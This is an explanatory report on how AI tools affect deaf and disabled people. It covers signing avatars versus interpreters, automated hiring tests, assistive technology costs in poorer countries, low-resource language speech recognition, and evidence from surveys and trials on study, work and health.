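A signing avatar is a computer-generated figure that turns words into sign language. In a 2025 discussion paper, the British Deaf Association distinguishes translation from interpreting. Translation is prepared in advance, so someone can check it before the public sees it. Interpreting happens live, as when a deaf patient talks to a doctor. The association found that avatars appeared to work for narrow uses such as train station displays, but could not yet interpret live between English and British Sign Language (BSL). In July 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Driven Sign Language Interpreting Avatars* (Oncins, 2026) still described sign language interpretation as "a major challenge" for AI.

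Interpreters are expensive. The FCC pays $4.35 to $8.61 a minute for video calls in which an interpreter relays between a deaf signer and a hearing person, roughly five to nine times the rate for automatic captions. No signing avatar can do that job yet, so there is no price to compare. Once an avatar system for station announcements exists, each extra message costs very little. The British Deaf Association warns that public bodies may buy systems that sound cheap but create costs later. For example, a hospital might have to repeat an appointment because the patient misunderstood the instructions.

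Besides converting words, interpreters ask for clarification, notice when someone is lost and adjust to regional dialects. One deaf person quoted by the association wondered whether an AI interpreter could answer a question. Another thought AI might protect confidentiality in new ways, which could matter to someone who knows the local interpreter socially.

Deaf organisations mostly object to carelessly replacing human signers with signing avatars, rather than to the avatars themselves. The British Deaf Association is neither for nor against avatars in principle, but wants deaf people to lead their development. The *WFD and WASLI Statement on Use of Signing Avatars* (2018), from the World Federation of the Deaf and the World Association of Sign Language Interpreters, cautions against replacing human signers because avatars sign less well. *AI and British Sign Language* (2025), from the British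 deaf charity RNID, suggests that most signers might accept an avatar for public transport information but not for a cancer diagnosis. In 2026 seven charities began a public dialogue with signers about such questions, according to RNID's *Groundbreaking public dialogue on AI and BSL begins* (2026).

Public bodies are already buying signing AI without enough deaf involvement, according to *BSL Is Not for Sale* (Hickman, Hagerty and Powell, 2025). The paper also describes how interpreter shortages, regional inequalities and tight budgets leave many deaf people without an interpreter. Signing avatars could make this worse if they reduced the work available to interpreters and fewer people trained for the job. A deaf patient might then find it harder to get a human interpreter, even for appointments that everyone agrees need one.

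### Chatbots, automated tests and staff

A chatbot can save an organisation far more per conversation than automatic captions save per minute. In 2019 the research firm Gartner put the average cost of a customer contact at $8.01 by phone, email or live chat, and about $0.10 through a website or app. Those figures predate modern chatbots, which cost more to run than a web page but still much less than staff.

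Most AI users in the AFB survey said they would choose a human over a chatbot for technical support. Silverman and colleagues found that 55 percent would choose a human and 38 percent a chatbot when no sensitive information was involved. When they would have to share something like an account number, 75 percent of disabled and 69 percent of non-disabled participants chose a human. The survey did not include people who avoid AI, who would probably choose humans more often.

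Employers also use software instead of staff to test and interview job applicants. Of the participants who had recently looked for work, 197 (42 percent) had taken an automated test or interview. Among them, 15.4 percent of disabled people (21 of about 136) said they had "other trouble" completing it, compared with 4.9 percent of non-disabled people (three of about 61). "Other trouble" meant problems besides running out of time or having to change something on their computer.

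The size of the gap is very uncertain because the numbers are so small. The rate for non-disabled people would have doubled if three more of them had reported trouble. We calculate that if there were no real difference between the groups, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4 percent of the time. The true gap could be from about 1 to 18 percentage points. Disabled people probably have more trouble with these tests, but we cannot conclude from these figures that they have three times as much.

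The survey also can't show that automation caused the difference. Silverman and colleagues counted ordinary multiple-choice tests on a computer as well as AI interviews. They did not ask how applicants fared in interviews with people, which may also be difficult for a deaf applicant.

Individual accounts show how the tests caused problems for disabled applicants. One blind applicant had to take a spoken English test that sternly warned against having any other application open, so they closed their screen reader and hired a friend to click the buttons with the mouse. An applicant with a physical disability had to submit a video showing their face from many angles, and needed a caregiver's help because they couldn't hold the phone or turn their head to the right. A third applicant, who was blind or had low vision, used ChatGPT to describe the pictures in a test, but the descriptions kept changing.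 The applicant thought this might be why they didn't get the job.

These applicants needed help to get through the tests, and the blind applicant had to pay for it. A human examiner could have read out the buttons, but without one, someone with no spare money and no friend nearby might have had to give up.

Software can also reject an applicant when a human might have asked a follow-up question. The EEOC (2022), the US agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, gives an invented example. A chatbot asks applicants for a cashier's job whether they can stand for three hours. Omar, a wheelchair user, answers no, and the chatbot ends the interview. A human interviewer might have asked whether he could do the job sitting down.

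### When there was no human service to lose

Many deaf and disabled people have no human service for AI to take away. Kang (2025) argues in *The BDA is right to signal caution on AI and BSL* that there are too few qualified interpreters for every interaction with a deaf person. Kang works for a company that provides sign language services, but deaf organisations describe the same shortage. The World Federation of the Deaf's *Position Paper on the right of deaf people* reports too few qualified interpreters of International Sign, which deaf people use at international events. According to the federation, even the United Nations denied sign language access at a 2025 session of its own disability rights committee.

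Signing avatars at stations are a good example of AI adding a service. Railways did not employ an interpreter on every platform, so a deaf passenger who signs but struggles to read English may never have been able to understand announcements about delays. The National Law Review's *Real-Time Accessibility*, a press release about the company that makes the avatar on Britain's railways, presents it as complementing interpreters, who remain essential in medical and legal settings.

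Everyday captions have a similar benefit. Just over half the deaf and hard-of-hearing caption users in the AFB survey used AI captions at least once a day. Hiring a human captioner for an hour every working day would cost almost £20,000 a year at the lowest British rate. Hardly anyone could pay that to follow videos and chat with colleagues, so without AI captions they would probably have no captions for most of these uses.

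Some people also use AI for a service they have never received from a person. Of the AFB participants who had used AI for psychotherapy, 27 percent had never seen a human therapist, and 17 percent gave lower cost as a reason for trying AI. Among those who had tried both, 43 percent found AI less helpful and 29 percent found it more helpful. Even if AI is worse than a therapist, it may still help someone who can't afford one. However, four participants described dangerous responses, such as diet advice to a person with an eating disorder.

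*Nothing about us without us* (2025), an international survey of deaf people about sign language technology, found that the availability of interpreters appeared to shape participants' views. Some feared that the technology would replace interpreters, while others saw a use for it when no interpreter was available.

### How to tell replacement from addition

Counting how many people receive some kind of service is not enough. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 appointments a year with deaf patients who sign, and a live signing avatar one day becomes available. The table shows two invented outcomes.

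| | Before | Avatar added | Avatar replaces interpreters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human interpreter | 600 | 600 | 200 |
| Avatar | 0 | 300 | 750 |
| No interpreting | 400 | 100 | 50 |
| Share with some service | 60% | 90% | 95% |

The hospital that replaces its interpreters can report the highest coverage, even though 400 appointments no longer have a human interpreter. Suppose an interpreter is worth 10 points to a patient and the avatar is worth 4. The total benefit rises from 6,000 to 7,200 points if the hospital adds the avatar, but falls to 5,000 if it replaces interpreters. If the avatar improves until it is worth 6 points, replacement brings the total to 6,500, which is above the original 6,000, but the patients who lost their interpreters are still worse off.

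To tell the two apart, researchers need to know how many hours of human service an organisation provided, how many requests it refused and how long people waited, both before and after it adopted AI. They also need to know who lost the human service, since a confident, well-educated patient may insist on an interpreter and get one. If hospitals introduced avatars at different times, researchers could compare early adopters with hospitals that had not yet introduced them, to help separate the effect of the avatars from that of a general shortage of interpreters or money.

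It also matters whether users had a real choice. If the automated line answers at once and the human line takes an hour to answer, most people will use the automated one even if they would rather talk to a person.

### Rights to a human or offline route

Few rules guarantee outright that disabled people can get help from a human. In its January 2026 notice, the FCC asked whether every text relay service should have to include a human option, but it proposed no definite rule. According to The JCR (2026), the Communication Access Real Time (CART) Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require human-generated captioning. The magazine supports the bill, and its publisher represents captioners, who would gain work from it.

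Existing disability law gives deaf people limited protection against having human interpreters replaced by AI. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, state and local governments must give primary consideration to the kind of help a disabled person asks for, but can provide something else that works equally well. In Britain, the British Sign Language Act 2022 requires government departments to report on how they promote the language, but does not entitle anyone to an interpreter. The Equality Act 2010 requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments, which can include an interpreter. What is reasonable depends partly on cost, so a cheap AI signing avatar could make it harder for a deaf patient to argue for an interpreter unless they can show that the avatar isn't good enough.

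European data protection law lets people ask for human intervention when software alone makes a decision that seriously affects them, such as rejecting a job application. This could help an applicant like Omar challenge a rejection, but it does not entitle him to a human interviewer. Since June 2026, EU rules on financial services sold remotely have let customers ask for a person when a company uses a chatbot to explain a contract.

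Some people need a way to use services without a computer. Many parents in the Family Fund survey, for example, had no suitable device. A 2024 law in the Brussels region generally requires public bodies that offer online services to keep serving people in person, by phone and by post.

A guaranteed human option need not be very expensive if most people rarely use it. If American callers chose a human assistant for 15 percent of captioned minutes, the average payment at current rates would be about $1.03 a minute, 8 percent more than for automatic captions alone. The real cost could be higher because assistants have to be on duty even when nobody needs them. One automatic captioning company objected that it would have to set up its own call centre. But another said it was willing to work out how to sell human captioning to its rivals, which would let small companies offer the option without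 hiring their own assistants.

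## Disabled people in poorer countries

In some low- and middle-income countries, as few as 3 percent of the people who need an assistive product have one, compared with about 90 percent in some rich countries. These estimates come from a 2022 global report by the World Health Organization and UNICEF, the UN children's agency. The report's press release, *Almost one billion children and adults with disabilities and older persons* (2022), says that more than 2.5 billion people need at least one assistive product, such as a wheelchair, a hearing aid or a communication app, and that nearly a billion of them go without.

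The true gap between countries may be wider. WHO collected the data between 2019 and 2021, partly through household surveys that asked people what they used and what they needed. A blind farmer who has never heard of a screen reader won't say he needs one, so the survey doesn't count his need. The figures also include glasses, which far more people need than any other product. Suppose 80 people in a district need glasses and 76 have them, while 20 people need something else and four have it. Access would be 80 percent overall, but only 20 percent for everything except glasses.

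In September 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on assistive technology, without a vote and with 41 sponsors, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). Saima Saleem, a visually impaired Pakistani diplomat who uses assistive technology, drafted and negotiated it. The resolution encourages countries to list the assistive products they consider essential and budget for them, according to *UN General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on access to assistive technology* (2026), a press release from ATscale, a partnership that promotes such products. General Assembly resolutions do not oblige governments to spend anything. ATscale put access to assistive technology at under 10 percent in low-income countries, but gave no new measurement.

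### Phones and internet use

Most people who are offline in poorer countries live within reach of a mobile network. GSMA (2025), the mobile industry's trade body, estimates that 96 percent of the world's people have mobile internet coverage but only 58 percent use it on their own device, leaving 3.1 billion who have coverage but don't use it. GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025 Overview Report* (2025) adds that offline people are more likely to be poor, less educated, rural, female or disabled.

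*Understanding the mobile disability gap* (GSMA, 2019) found that disabled people in both Kenya and Bangladesh were less likely than non-disabled people to own a phone. GSMA states such gaps in relative terms, so they can look larger than differences in percentage points. If 50 percent of non-disabled people and 20 percent of disabled people owned a smartphone, GSMA would call this a gap of 60 percent, because disabled people would be 60 percent less likely to own one.

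Owning a phone rather than borrowing one matters especially to blind people. A screen reader changes how a touchscreen responds, so one tap reads out a button and two taps press it. A blind woman who borrows her brother's phone has to switch the screen reader on and off each time, and he can see any letter she has photographed.

### Data, electricity and import prices

Free AI apps still use data, and the cost can take up much of a small income. Kenya's cash transfer for people with severe disabilities has been 2,000 shillings a month, or about $15. If a gigabyte of data cost 200 shillings, it would take a tenth of that transfer, or 2% of a household income of 10,000 shillings a month. The data price and household income are round figures for illustration, not any network's current prices or a measured income.

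| Monthly use | Data | Cost in shillings | Share of the transfer | Share of the income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 photos a day, 2 MB each | 1.8 GB | 360 | 18% | 3.6% |
| 30 photos a day, shrunk to 0.2 MB each | 0.18 GB | 36 | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Live captions for 3 hours a day | 1.3 GB | 260 | 13% | 2.6% |
| Video calls to a sighted volunteer, 10 minutes a day | 2.25 GB | 450 | 23% | 4.5% |

The captions row assumes that the app compresses the sound before sending it. Without compression, captions could use eight times as much data. Developers can therefore make a free app much cheaper to use by shrinking what it sends, although a photo that has shrunk too far may no longer show the small print on a medicine packet. The volunteer's help is also free, but the data for the call costs more than the data for the photos.

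Data bundles that expire after a day are often cheap per gigabyte, but they are less suitable for a blind person who needs 60 megabytes every day than for someone who watches videos. An app that runs entirely on the phone avoids the data cost, but an old phone may not have enough memory to run it.

Electricity can cost more than data. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity at home, and many of them pay to charge their phones at a shop. If each charge costs 20 shillings, a person who uses the camera all day and needs a charge every day pays 600 shillings a month. A person with a mobility impairment may also have to pay someone to take the phone to the shop and back.

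Most poorer countries import their phones and hearing aids, so taxes and shipping add to the price. For example, a 25 percent import duty followed by a 16 percent sales tax would raise the price of an 8,000-shilling phone to 11,600 shillings, more than the household's monthly income.

Few governments in poorer countries have schemes like the British and Australian ones that pay for equipment. Around two-thirds of people who had assistive products paid for them out of pocket, according to WHO and UNICEF. That figure leaves out people who couldn't pay and went without.

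### Languages with little training data

AI models work best in languages with a lot of text and transcribed speech to train on. Having many speakers helps little if few of them write online. In 2023 OpenAI tested its GPT-4 model on a multiple-choice exam translated into many languages. GPT-4 got 85.5 percent right in English, 84.1 percent in Italian, 72.2 percent in Nepali and 62.0 percent in Telugu, an Indian language with more native speakers than Italian. Software translated the questions, so bad translations may explain part of the difference. Newer models do much better in languages like these.

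Language can also affect the price of an AI tool. AI models process text in short pieces called tokens, and they usually split a sentence in Telugu into more tokens than the same sentence in English. Companies charge developers by the token, so a charity that built an app to simplify official letters would pay more to process a letter written in Telugu than the same letter in English.

Image recognition has a similar problem with objects from poor homes. For *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues at Facebook tested commercial systems on photos of household items from many countries. The systems did worse on items from poorer households, probably because they were trained on too few photos of such homes. One labelled a bar of soap from a Nepali home as food. Today's models are far better.

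Speech recognition works even less well for people who have a speech impairment and speak a language that most software doesn't support. Whisper, OpenAI's free speech recognition model, supported 99 languages but not Akan, a Ghanaian language with more than nine million speakers. For *A Cookbook for Community-driven Data Collection of Impaired Speech in Low-Resource Languages*, Salihs, Wiafe and colleagues (2025) trained a small version of Whisper on about 100 hours of ordinary Akan speech. It got 29 percent of words wrong for typical speakers, but the median error rate for 11 people with impaired speech was 85 percent.

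After the researchers trained the model further on impaired speech from other people, the median error rate for the same 11 people fell to about 70 percent. One person's rate fell from 91 to 47 percent, but the model got more than half the words wrong even for the three people with mild impairments. In English, the best commercial service that Alsayegh and Masood tested got only 1 to 2 percent of words wrong for people with mild dysarthria.

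The two tests are not directly comparable. Many of the Akan recordings were spontaneous descriptions of pictures, which are harder to recognise than sentences read aloud. The rules for writing Akan are also still changing, and the transcribers often disagreed. The model could therefore recognise a word correctly and still be marked wrong for its spelling.

More speech recordings would help, but they are slow to collect. People with cerebral palsy took about four hours, including breaks, to produce 30 minutes of speech, and each needed a facilitator. English-language projects have often asked people to read sentences aloud at home. In Ghana, many participants had trouble reading sentences or repeating them exactly, so pictures worked better as prompts. Online recording attracted few people, partly because of unsuitable devices.

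*Enabling Automatic Disordered Speech Recognition* (2026) describes a larger collection of Akan speech, with about 50 hours of recordings, that includes people who have had strokes. Google's English collection has more than 2,000 hours, according to RAIL KNUST, an AI laboratory at a Ghanaian university. Global Disability Innovation Hub's *Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) tailored for African languages and speech diversity* (2025) reports that researchers in Kenya had recorded 52 people with speech impairments by November 2025 and planned to release the recordings and models for free.

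### Local sign languages

The world has more than 300 sign languages, and a tool that recognises American Sign Language won't work for a deaf person who signs in Bangladesh. Captions are little help to deaf people who never had the chance to go to school and can't read.

Religious material is the largest source of video for many smaller sign languages. *JWSign* (Gueuwou et al., 2023) collects about 2,500 hours of Bible translations in 98 sign languages, published by Jehovah's Witnesses. It gives researchers training data for languages that had almost none. But the videos contain few signs for mobile money or blood tests, and most of the signing is prepared, whereas a patient at a clinic signs quickly and informally.

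### Studies with disabled users

The closest thing to a field trial of an AI phone app in these countries is a six-week pilot in Accra and Tamale, in Ghana. Local speech and language therapists helped train 20 adults with speech impairments to use Project Relate, a Google app that transcribes a person's speech or repeats it in a clearer voice. RAIL KNUST gives the project team's account of the pilot. Users included a university student and a human rights lawyer, Adwoa, who both have cerebral palsy. Adwoa had been denied access to courtrooms because of her speech and said the app was helping her re-establish herself professionally.

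The app worked only in English, so someone who speaks only Akan couldn't have used it, and users had to make their speech sound more American. It didn't recognise common words such as "fufu" and "jollof rice", so users had to add these by hand, which is hard for someone who has trouble typing or spelling. The account doesn't include the app's accuracy or how many of the 20 people kept using it. A lawyer and a university student are also much better educated than most disabled Ghanaians.

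*Comparison of the Effectiveness of Smart Vision Glasses* (Gogate, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested Indian-made glasses that warn the wearer about obstacles through an earpiece. Twenty-nine blind students in India, with an average age of 15, walked one route inside their school and another outside. They walked each route with only a white cane and with both the cane and the glasses.

| | Cane only | Cane and glasses |
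|---|---|---|
| Collisions indoors (100 m) | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Collisions outdoors (410 m) | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Time indoors | 229 seconds | 255 seconds |
| Time outdoors | 578 seconds | 626 seconds |

When they wore the glasses, the students had fewer than half as many collisions and felt more confident, though they walked 8 to 11 percent more slowly.

Practice may explain some of the improvement. Gogate and colleagues call the study a crossover trial, in which the order of the two conditions normally varies. But they describe the students walking the indoor course with only the cane first and getting the glasses later. If every student followed that order, they already knew where the chairs and plant pots were when they put the glasses on.

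One set of results also seems to contradict the others. The researchers recorded whether each walk included any collision, and the outdoor average rose from 0.1 with the cane to 0.6 with the glasses. If 1 meant a collision, only about one cane walk in ten had any, which doesn't fit the average of 1.6 collisions per walk. The figures make sense if the researchers coded the answers backwards. In that case, about 90 percent of outdoor walks with the cane included a collision, and about 40 percent with the glasses.

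For *The Social Network* (2020), Barbareschi, Holloway and colleagues interviewed and observed people with visual impairments in Kibera, an informal settlement in Nairobi. Some used their phones independently, while others needed help or had someone else operate the phone for them. The phones helped people maintain their social networks, which they also needed in order to use the phones. The study was about mobile phones in general, not AI, but a visual description app would probably be just as hard to set up alone.

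### Can a cheap phone replace specialist equipment?

Supporters of phone-based tools argue that a free app on a cheap phone can spare disabled people the cost of specialist equipment. This is plausible for some tasks, such as reading print, identifying banknotes and captioning speech, which each used to need a separate device.

None of the studies in Ghana, India and Kenya compared a phone app with specialist equipment. The students in India used special glasses and still carried their canes. The closest evidence is from England, where the Department for Education found that free text-reading software could be enough for many students, but those students already had computers, internet connections and an assessor to advise them. The case for phone apps instead of specialist equipment is therefore strongest for people who can already use a smartphone, speak a well-supported language and mainly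 need help reading print.

Phone apps can't replace many of the products that disabled people in poorer countries lack, such as wheelchairs and artificial legs. A person who is both deaf and blind can't hear a phone read a letter or see its captions, and may need a braille display that costs several times as much as the phone. A white cane costs a few dollars and, unlike a phone, never needs charging.

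But specialist equipment was never a realistic option for many people. For them, an app that makes some mistakes may still be better than waiting two days for a relative to read a letter.

A free app can also stop being available. Google's *Project Relate* is not accepting new users, according to its web page, though existing users can keep using their speech models. A Ghanaian who heard about Adwoa's success and wanted to try the same app would have to find another one. The free models planned in Kenya could remain available for longer, because a local university could keep them running if the original team left, but someone would still have to turn them into an app and pay for the servers.

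## Results in study, work and health

Studies of disabled people's results with AI have mostly recorded satisfaction (whether people like a tool) and self-reported gains (whether they believe it helps), rather than measured gains such as higher marks. A student may like a chatbot and believe that it improves her essays but still get the same marks as before.

People can be wrong about how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, 16 experienced programmers used AI tools for a randomly chosen set of tasks and did the rest without them. Afterwards they thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but they had taken 19 percent longer with it. Coding tools have improved a lot since then. People may also judge some benefits more reliably than speed. For example, a blind man knows whether he can now read his post without waiting for his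 sister to visit.

### Disabled students

Zhao, Cox and Chen (2025) surveyed 124 disabled students at the University of Sheffield in early 2024 for *The Use of Generative AI by Students with Disabilities in Higher Education*. The most common conditions were ADHD, dyslexia and autism. Seventy-seven percent of the students used generative AI, mostly ChatGPT, and 91 percent paid nothing for it. They felt that AI made them more efficient, but were less sure that it had improved their performance and much less sure that it engaged them more in learning.

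*Exploring the affordances of generative AI in academic writing* (Zhao, Chen and Cox, 2025) looked more closely at the same students' answers. AI helped the students understand difficult material, express their ideas and plan their writing, but it did little for low motivation or poor time management. When the survey asked how disability affected their writing, 30 of the 104 students who described a problem mentioned proofreading and 22 mentioned reading, compared with 13 for energy or motivation and 10 for time management. AI therefore seems to help with the most common problems, but it may do much less for students who can write well and have trouble keeping track of deadlines.

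Only 124 of the university's 7,188 registered disabled students, fewer than 2 percent, gave usable answers, and those with strong views on AI may have been the most likely to reply. The survey included no non-disabled students for comparison and did not collect marks. The researchers were still interviewing students when they published the second paper.

In the AFB survey, 279 participants had taken a course in the previous two years, and 53 percent of them had used AI to help them learn. Of those who had, 61 percent said it made learning easier, 12 percent said it did not and 27 percent were unsure, according to Silverman and colleagues. Participants with and without disabilities used AI to summarise texts and explain academic material, but disabled participants mentioned these uses more often. Some disabled participants also used it to make course materials work with a screen reader.

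### The claim that disabled students gain less

A press claim that disabled students gain less from AI tools comes from a Spanish survey. Suriá-Martínez, García-Castillo and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Emotional Support*, surveyed 88 disabled and 270 non-disabled students in Alicante. Disabled students rated AI less useful, both for information (3.4 out of 5, compared with 3.7) and for emotional support (2.9, compared with 3.2).

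These ratings measure students' opinions of AI, not what they gained from it. Students rated how far they agreed with statements such as "AI's answers are clear and accurate" or "AI can reduce loneliness". The questionnaire had no questions about marks, or about whether AI let students do something their disability would otherwise prevent. The difference is also modest. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen non-disabled student would rate AI more useful for information than a randomly chosen disabled student would about 60 percent of the time.

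Disabled students also used AI less often than other students, scoring 3.0 out of 5 for frequency compared with 3.6. This difference could account for half to four-fifths of the gap in overall usefulness, by a rough calculation from the paper's figures. The range is wide because use and usefulness were less strongly correlated among disabled students (0.29) than among other students (0.45).

Suriá-Martínez and colleagues suggest that accessibility barriers may prevent disabled students who use AI frequently from having a good experience with it. That is plausible, but students who have no better option may use AI every day despite having a low opinion of it, like some of the disabled Americans in Johnson and colleagues' focus groups. This would also weaken the correlation.

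The paper's disabled group included 16 students with an intellectual disability and only 10 with a visual impairment, and the researchers did not compare types of disability. The statistics on frequency of use also conflict, because the averages imply a much clearer difference between the groups than the significance test does.

### Better work or more learning?

Gains measured only while people use AI may not show how well they can work without it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students maths practice with or without an AI chatbot. Compared with students who had no chatbot, those with an ordinary one did 48 percent better in practice but 17 percent worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. The researchers did not report results for disabled students.

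A test without AI can be unfair to a disabled student. Taking away a blind student's visual description tool before a chemistry exam would be like taking away another student's glasses. But if a dyslexic history student uses AI to write her argument as well as correct her spelling, her essay no longer shows whether she can make an argument. Researchers therefore need to separate the skill a course teaches from the obstacles a disability creates, and let students use AI only to overcome the obstacles.

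### Trials at work

Of the employed participants in the AFB survey who used AI at work, 56 percent said it made their job easier and 44 percent said it made their job harder. These figures add up to 100 percent, so participants probably could not answer that AI made no difference, and some of the 44 percent may have meant only that it didn't help. Silverman and colleagues found no major difference in the answers by disability.

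Other results from the same survey were much more favourable. Among people who used AI for taking notes and writing, 45 percent said it saved them a lot of time and 41 percent a little. AI can save time on one task and still make a job harder, for example if a manager then expects twice as many reports. Disabled participants were also more likely to use AI for access at work. Thirty-two percent used visual descriptions, compared with 13 percent of non-disabled participants, and 25 percent used captions, compared with 14 percent. People who gave similar overall answers may therefore have benefited in different ways, for example if one finishes her emails sooner and another can take part in a meeting.

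British government trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, provide some evidence about neurodivergent staff. For the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), 1,000 staff received licences for three months, and about a third returned a diary of their use. Seventy-two percent were satisfied, and neurodivergent staff were significantly more satisfied than others. However, the evaluators compared satisfaction on two measures across at least eight characteristics, so one or two differences could easily look significant by chance.

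Higher satisfaction did not clearly lead to more work getting done. Staff reported small time savings on most tasks, especially writing, but the evaluators found no evidence that these improved productivity. Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement either. The evaluators counted time spent on a task as lost if staff did it only because they had Copilot, or if they did not use what Copilot produced.

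The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) covers a larger trial with a comparison group. Researchers surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 other staff in similar grades and parts of the department. After adjusting for differences such as job type and enthusiasm for AI, they estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. They also estimated that it raised job satisfaction by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale and users' ratings of their own work by 0.49 points.

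These estimates cover all users together and rely on what staff reported. The department gave licences to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, first come, first served, and did not survey anyone beforehand. Users may therefore have been more satisfied than other staff even before they got Copilot. The trial also left out frontline staff, such as those in jobcentres.

Participants in the UK government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, which gave licences to 20,000 staff across 12 organisations, reported saving 26 minutes a day. The Department for Work and Pensions points out that the trial had no formal comparison group.

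Office trials also exclude people without jobs. In South Korea, 34.9 percent of disabled people were employed in 2024, about 27 percentage points below the national rate (Roh, 2026, *AI-enabled integrated employment ecosystem for socially vulnerable groups*). If AI helped every disabled office worker there but made it harder for others to find a job, a workplace trial would show only the benefit.

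### Education and jobs across countries

Employment rates avoid the problem of self-reported gains, but they provide little evidence of what caused any change. Omri, Slimani and Afi (2025), in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Solutions*, studied 33 high-income countries from 2010 to 2022. They found that education improved disabled people's job prospects more where AI and digitalisation were further advanced.

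In a statistical model of this kind, the effect of education depends on the other two:

Effect of education = b₁ + b₂ × A + b₃ × D + b₄ × A × D

A is the level of AI and D is the level of digitalisation. b₁ is the effect of education when both are zero, b₂ and b₃ are what AI and digitalisation each add to that effect alone, and b₄ is what they add together. The researchers found that AI and digitalisation together strengthened the effect of education.

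They present this as a sign of AI's potential to include disabled people in the labour market. But the link between education and jobs can strengthen in different ways. Suppose 60 percent of disabled graduates and 40 percent of less-educated disabled people have jobs. If AI raises the graduates' rate to 70 percent and the other rate stays the same, the gap grows from 20 to 30 percentage points. The gap grows by the same amount if the graduates' rate stays at 60 percent and the other falls to 30 percent. AI increases inequality among disabled people in both cases, but people lose jobs only in the second.

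Using data from 27 high-tech countries between 2006 and 2022, Omri, Omri and Afi (2025) found in *Exploring the impact of AI on unemployment for people with disabilities* that AI at first increased unemployment among disabled people. They attribute this to automation and a mismatch of skills, and found that advanced education reduced the effect. Roh cites a study by Abid and colleagues in which AI's effect on disabled people's employment changed from negative to positive once adoption passed a certain level.

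Omri and colleagues measured AI by counting industrial robots and AI patents. Industrial robots may replace disabled machine operators, but they do not help blind clerks read forms. The data in both papers end in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so the results provide almost no evidence about generative AI. Countries with more robots and patents may also have different disability laws and benefits, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of AI.

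### Health information

Health researchers have mostly measured who looks for information and how they feel about it, rather than whether anyone's health improves. For *Generative AI use and social disparities in pediatric rehabilitation*, Şimşek and Güneş (2026) surveyed 204 parents in Türkiye whose children had speech and language disorders, and 28.4 percent said they had used ChatGPT for information about their child's condition or therapy.

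| Parents | Share who had used ChatGPT for this |
|---|---|
| High school education or less | 20.8% |
| Undergraduate education | 31.7% |
| Postgraduate education | 55.0% |
| Lowest income band | 15.4% |
| Middle income band | 35.6% |
| Highest income band | 29.2% |

Use rose steadily with education but not with income. Parents with postgraduate education had 5.2 times the odds of use of those with a high school education or less, after adjustment for age, sex, income and therapy. Starting from the 20.8 percent in the table, that would mean a rate of about 58 percent. But the survey included only about 20 parents with postgraduate education, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29 to 82 percent.

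Parents whose children had no therapy used ChatGPT least, at 16.7 percent, compared with 41.7 percent of parents whose children had it several times a year and 29.7 percent of those whose children had it at least monthly. This is the opposite of what we would expect if ChatGPT were filling in for missing professional help, and Şimşek and Güneş suggest that parents used it to supplement therapy. In this sample, AI advice mostly went to families who already had some professional help. The survey probably missed many other families because the researchers recruited parents online.

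The pattern may not hold elsewhere. Şimşek and Güneş cite American research in which people with a regular doctor and people with advanced degrees were less likely to use ChatGPT for health information. The survey also does not show that using ChatGPT helped, because it did not measure whether the children's speech improved or whether the parents got correct advice. In another study the researchers cite, medical experts found inaccuracies in more than a quarter of AI answers about children's health, while most parents trusted the answers and found them helpful.

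Disabled people may also get health information from AI without choosing to. In *Centering the Disabled User Experience of Health Information* (2025), a Virginia Tech dissertation, ten people searched the internet for answers to four health prompts and described what they were doing. All ten came across AI-generated information. Half reported physical fatigue while searching, and half found page layouts distracting. An AI summary at the top of the results could spare a tired person from opening several pages, but it could also discourage them from checking the information.

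The dissertation also includes a survey of 142 people about COVID-19 websites. People with developmental or mental health disabilities found the sites harder to use and were less satisfied with them. The correlations were weak (−0.21 and −0.24), so such disabilities accounted for only about 4 to 6 percent of the variation in the ratings. The survey asked about websites in general, so it can't show whether AI would have helped.

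Insurers' decisions affect disabled people's health too. In the AFB survey, 27.7 percent of disabled participants and 10.8 percent of non-disabled participants reported a healthcare denial in the past two years, such as an insurer refusing to pay for a medicine. Among those who reported a denial, 47 percent of disabled and 35 percent of non-disabled participants suspected AI was involved. Silverman and colleagues can't tell which denials AI prompted. Disabled people also tend to need more treatment, so they would probably have more requests refused even if humans made every decision.

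### Does AI help the least skilled most?

Economists have two competing predictions about AI and inequality. AI may help the least skilled most, because it gives them abilities that skilled people already have. Or it may help the most skilled, because they can tell good output from bad. A simple formula includes both effects:

Gain from AI = (a − s) − e × m × L

Here s is the value of the work a person does alone, and a is the value of that work with a correct AI answer. As with checking, e is the share of answers that are wrong, m is the chance of missing an error, and L is the loss from a missed error. Suppose a is 6, L is 20, the less skilled worker misses 80 percent of errors, and the more skilled worker misses 10 percent.

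| | Less skilled | More skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Value of work alone | 2 | 5 |
| Gain if 5% of answers are wrong | 4 − 0.8 = 3.2 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| Gain if 25% of answers are wrong | 4 − 4 = 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

The gap between the two workers shrinks from 3 to 0.7 when the AI makes few errors, but grows to 3.5 when it makes many. AI is therefore more likely to reduce inequality on tasks where it is usually right or where mistakes do little harm, and more likely to increase inequality where success depends on judging whether its answers are right.

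In 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT finished about 40 percent faster and their work scored 18 percent higher, and weaker writers gained the most. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved about 14 percent more problems an hour. New and less skilled agents improved by about a third, while the most skilled hardly gained.

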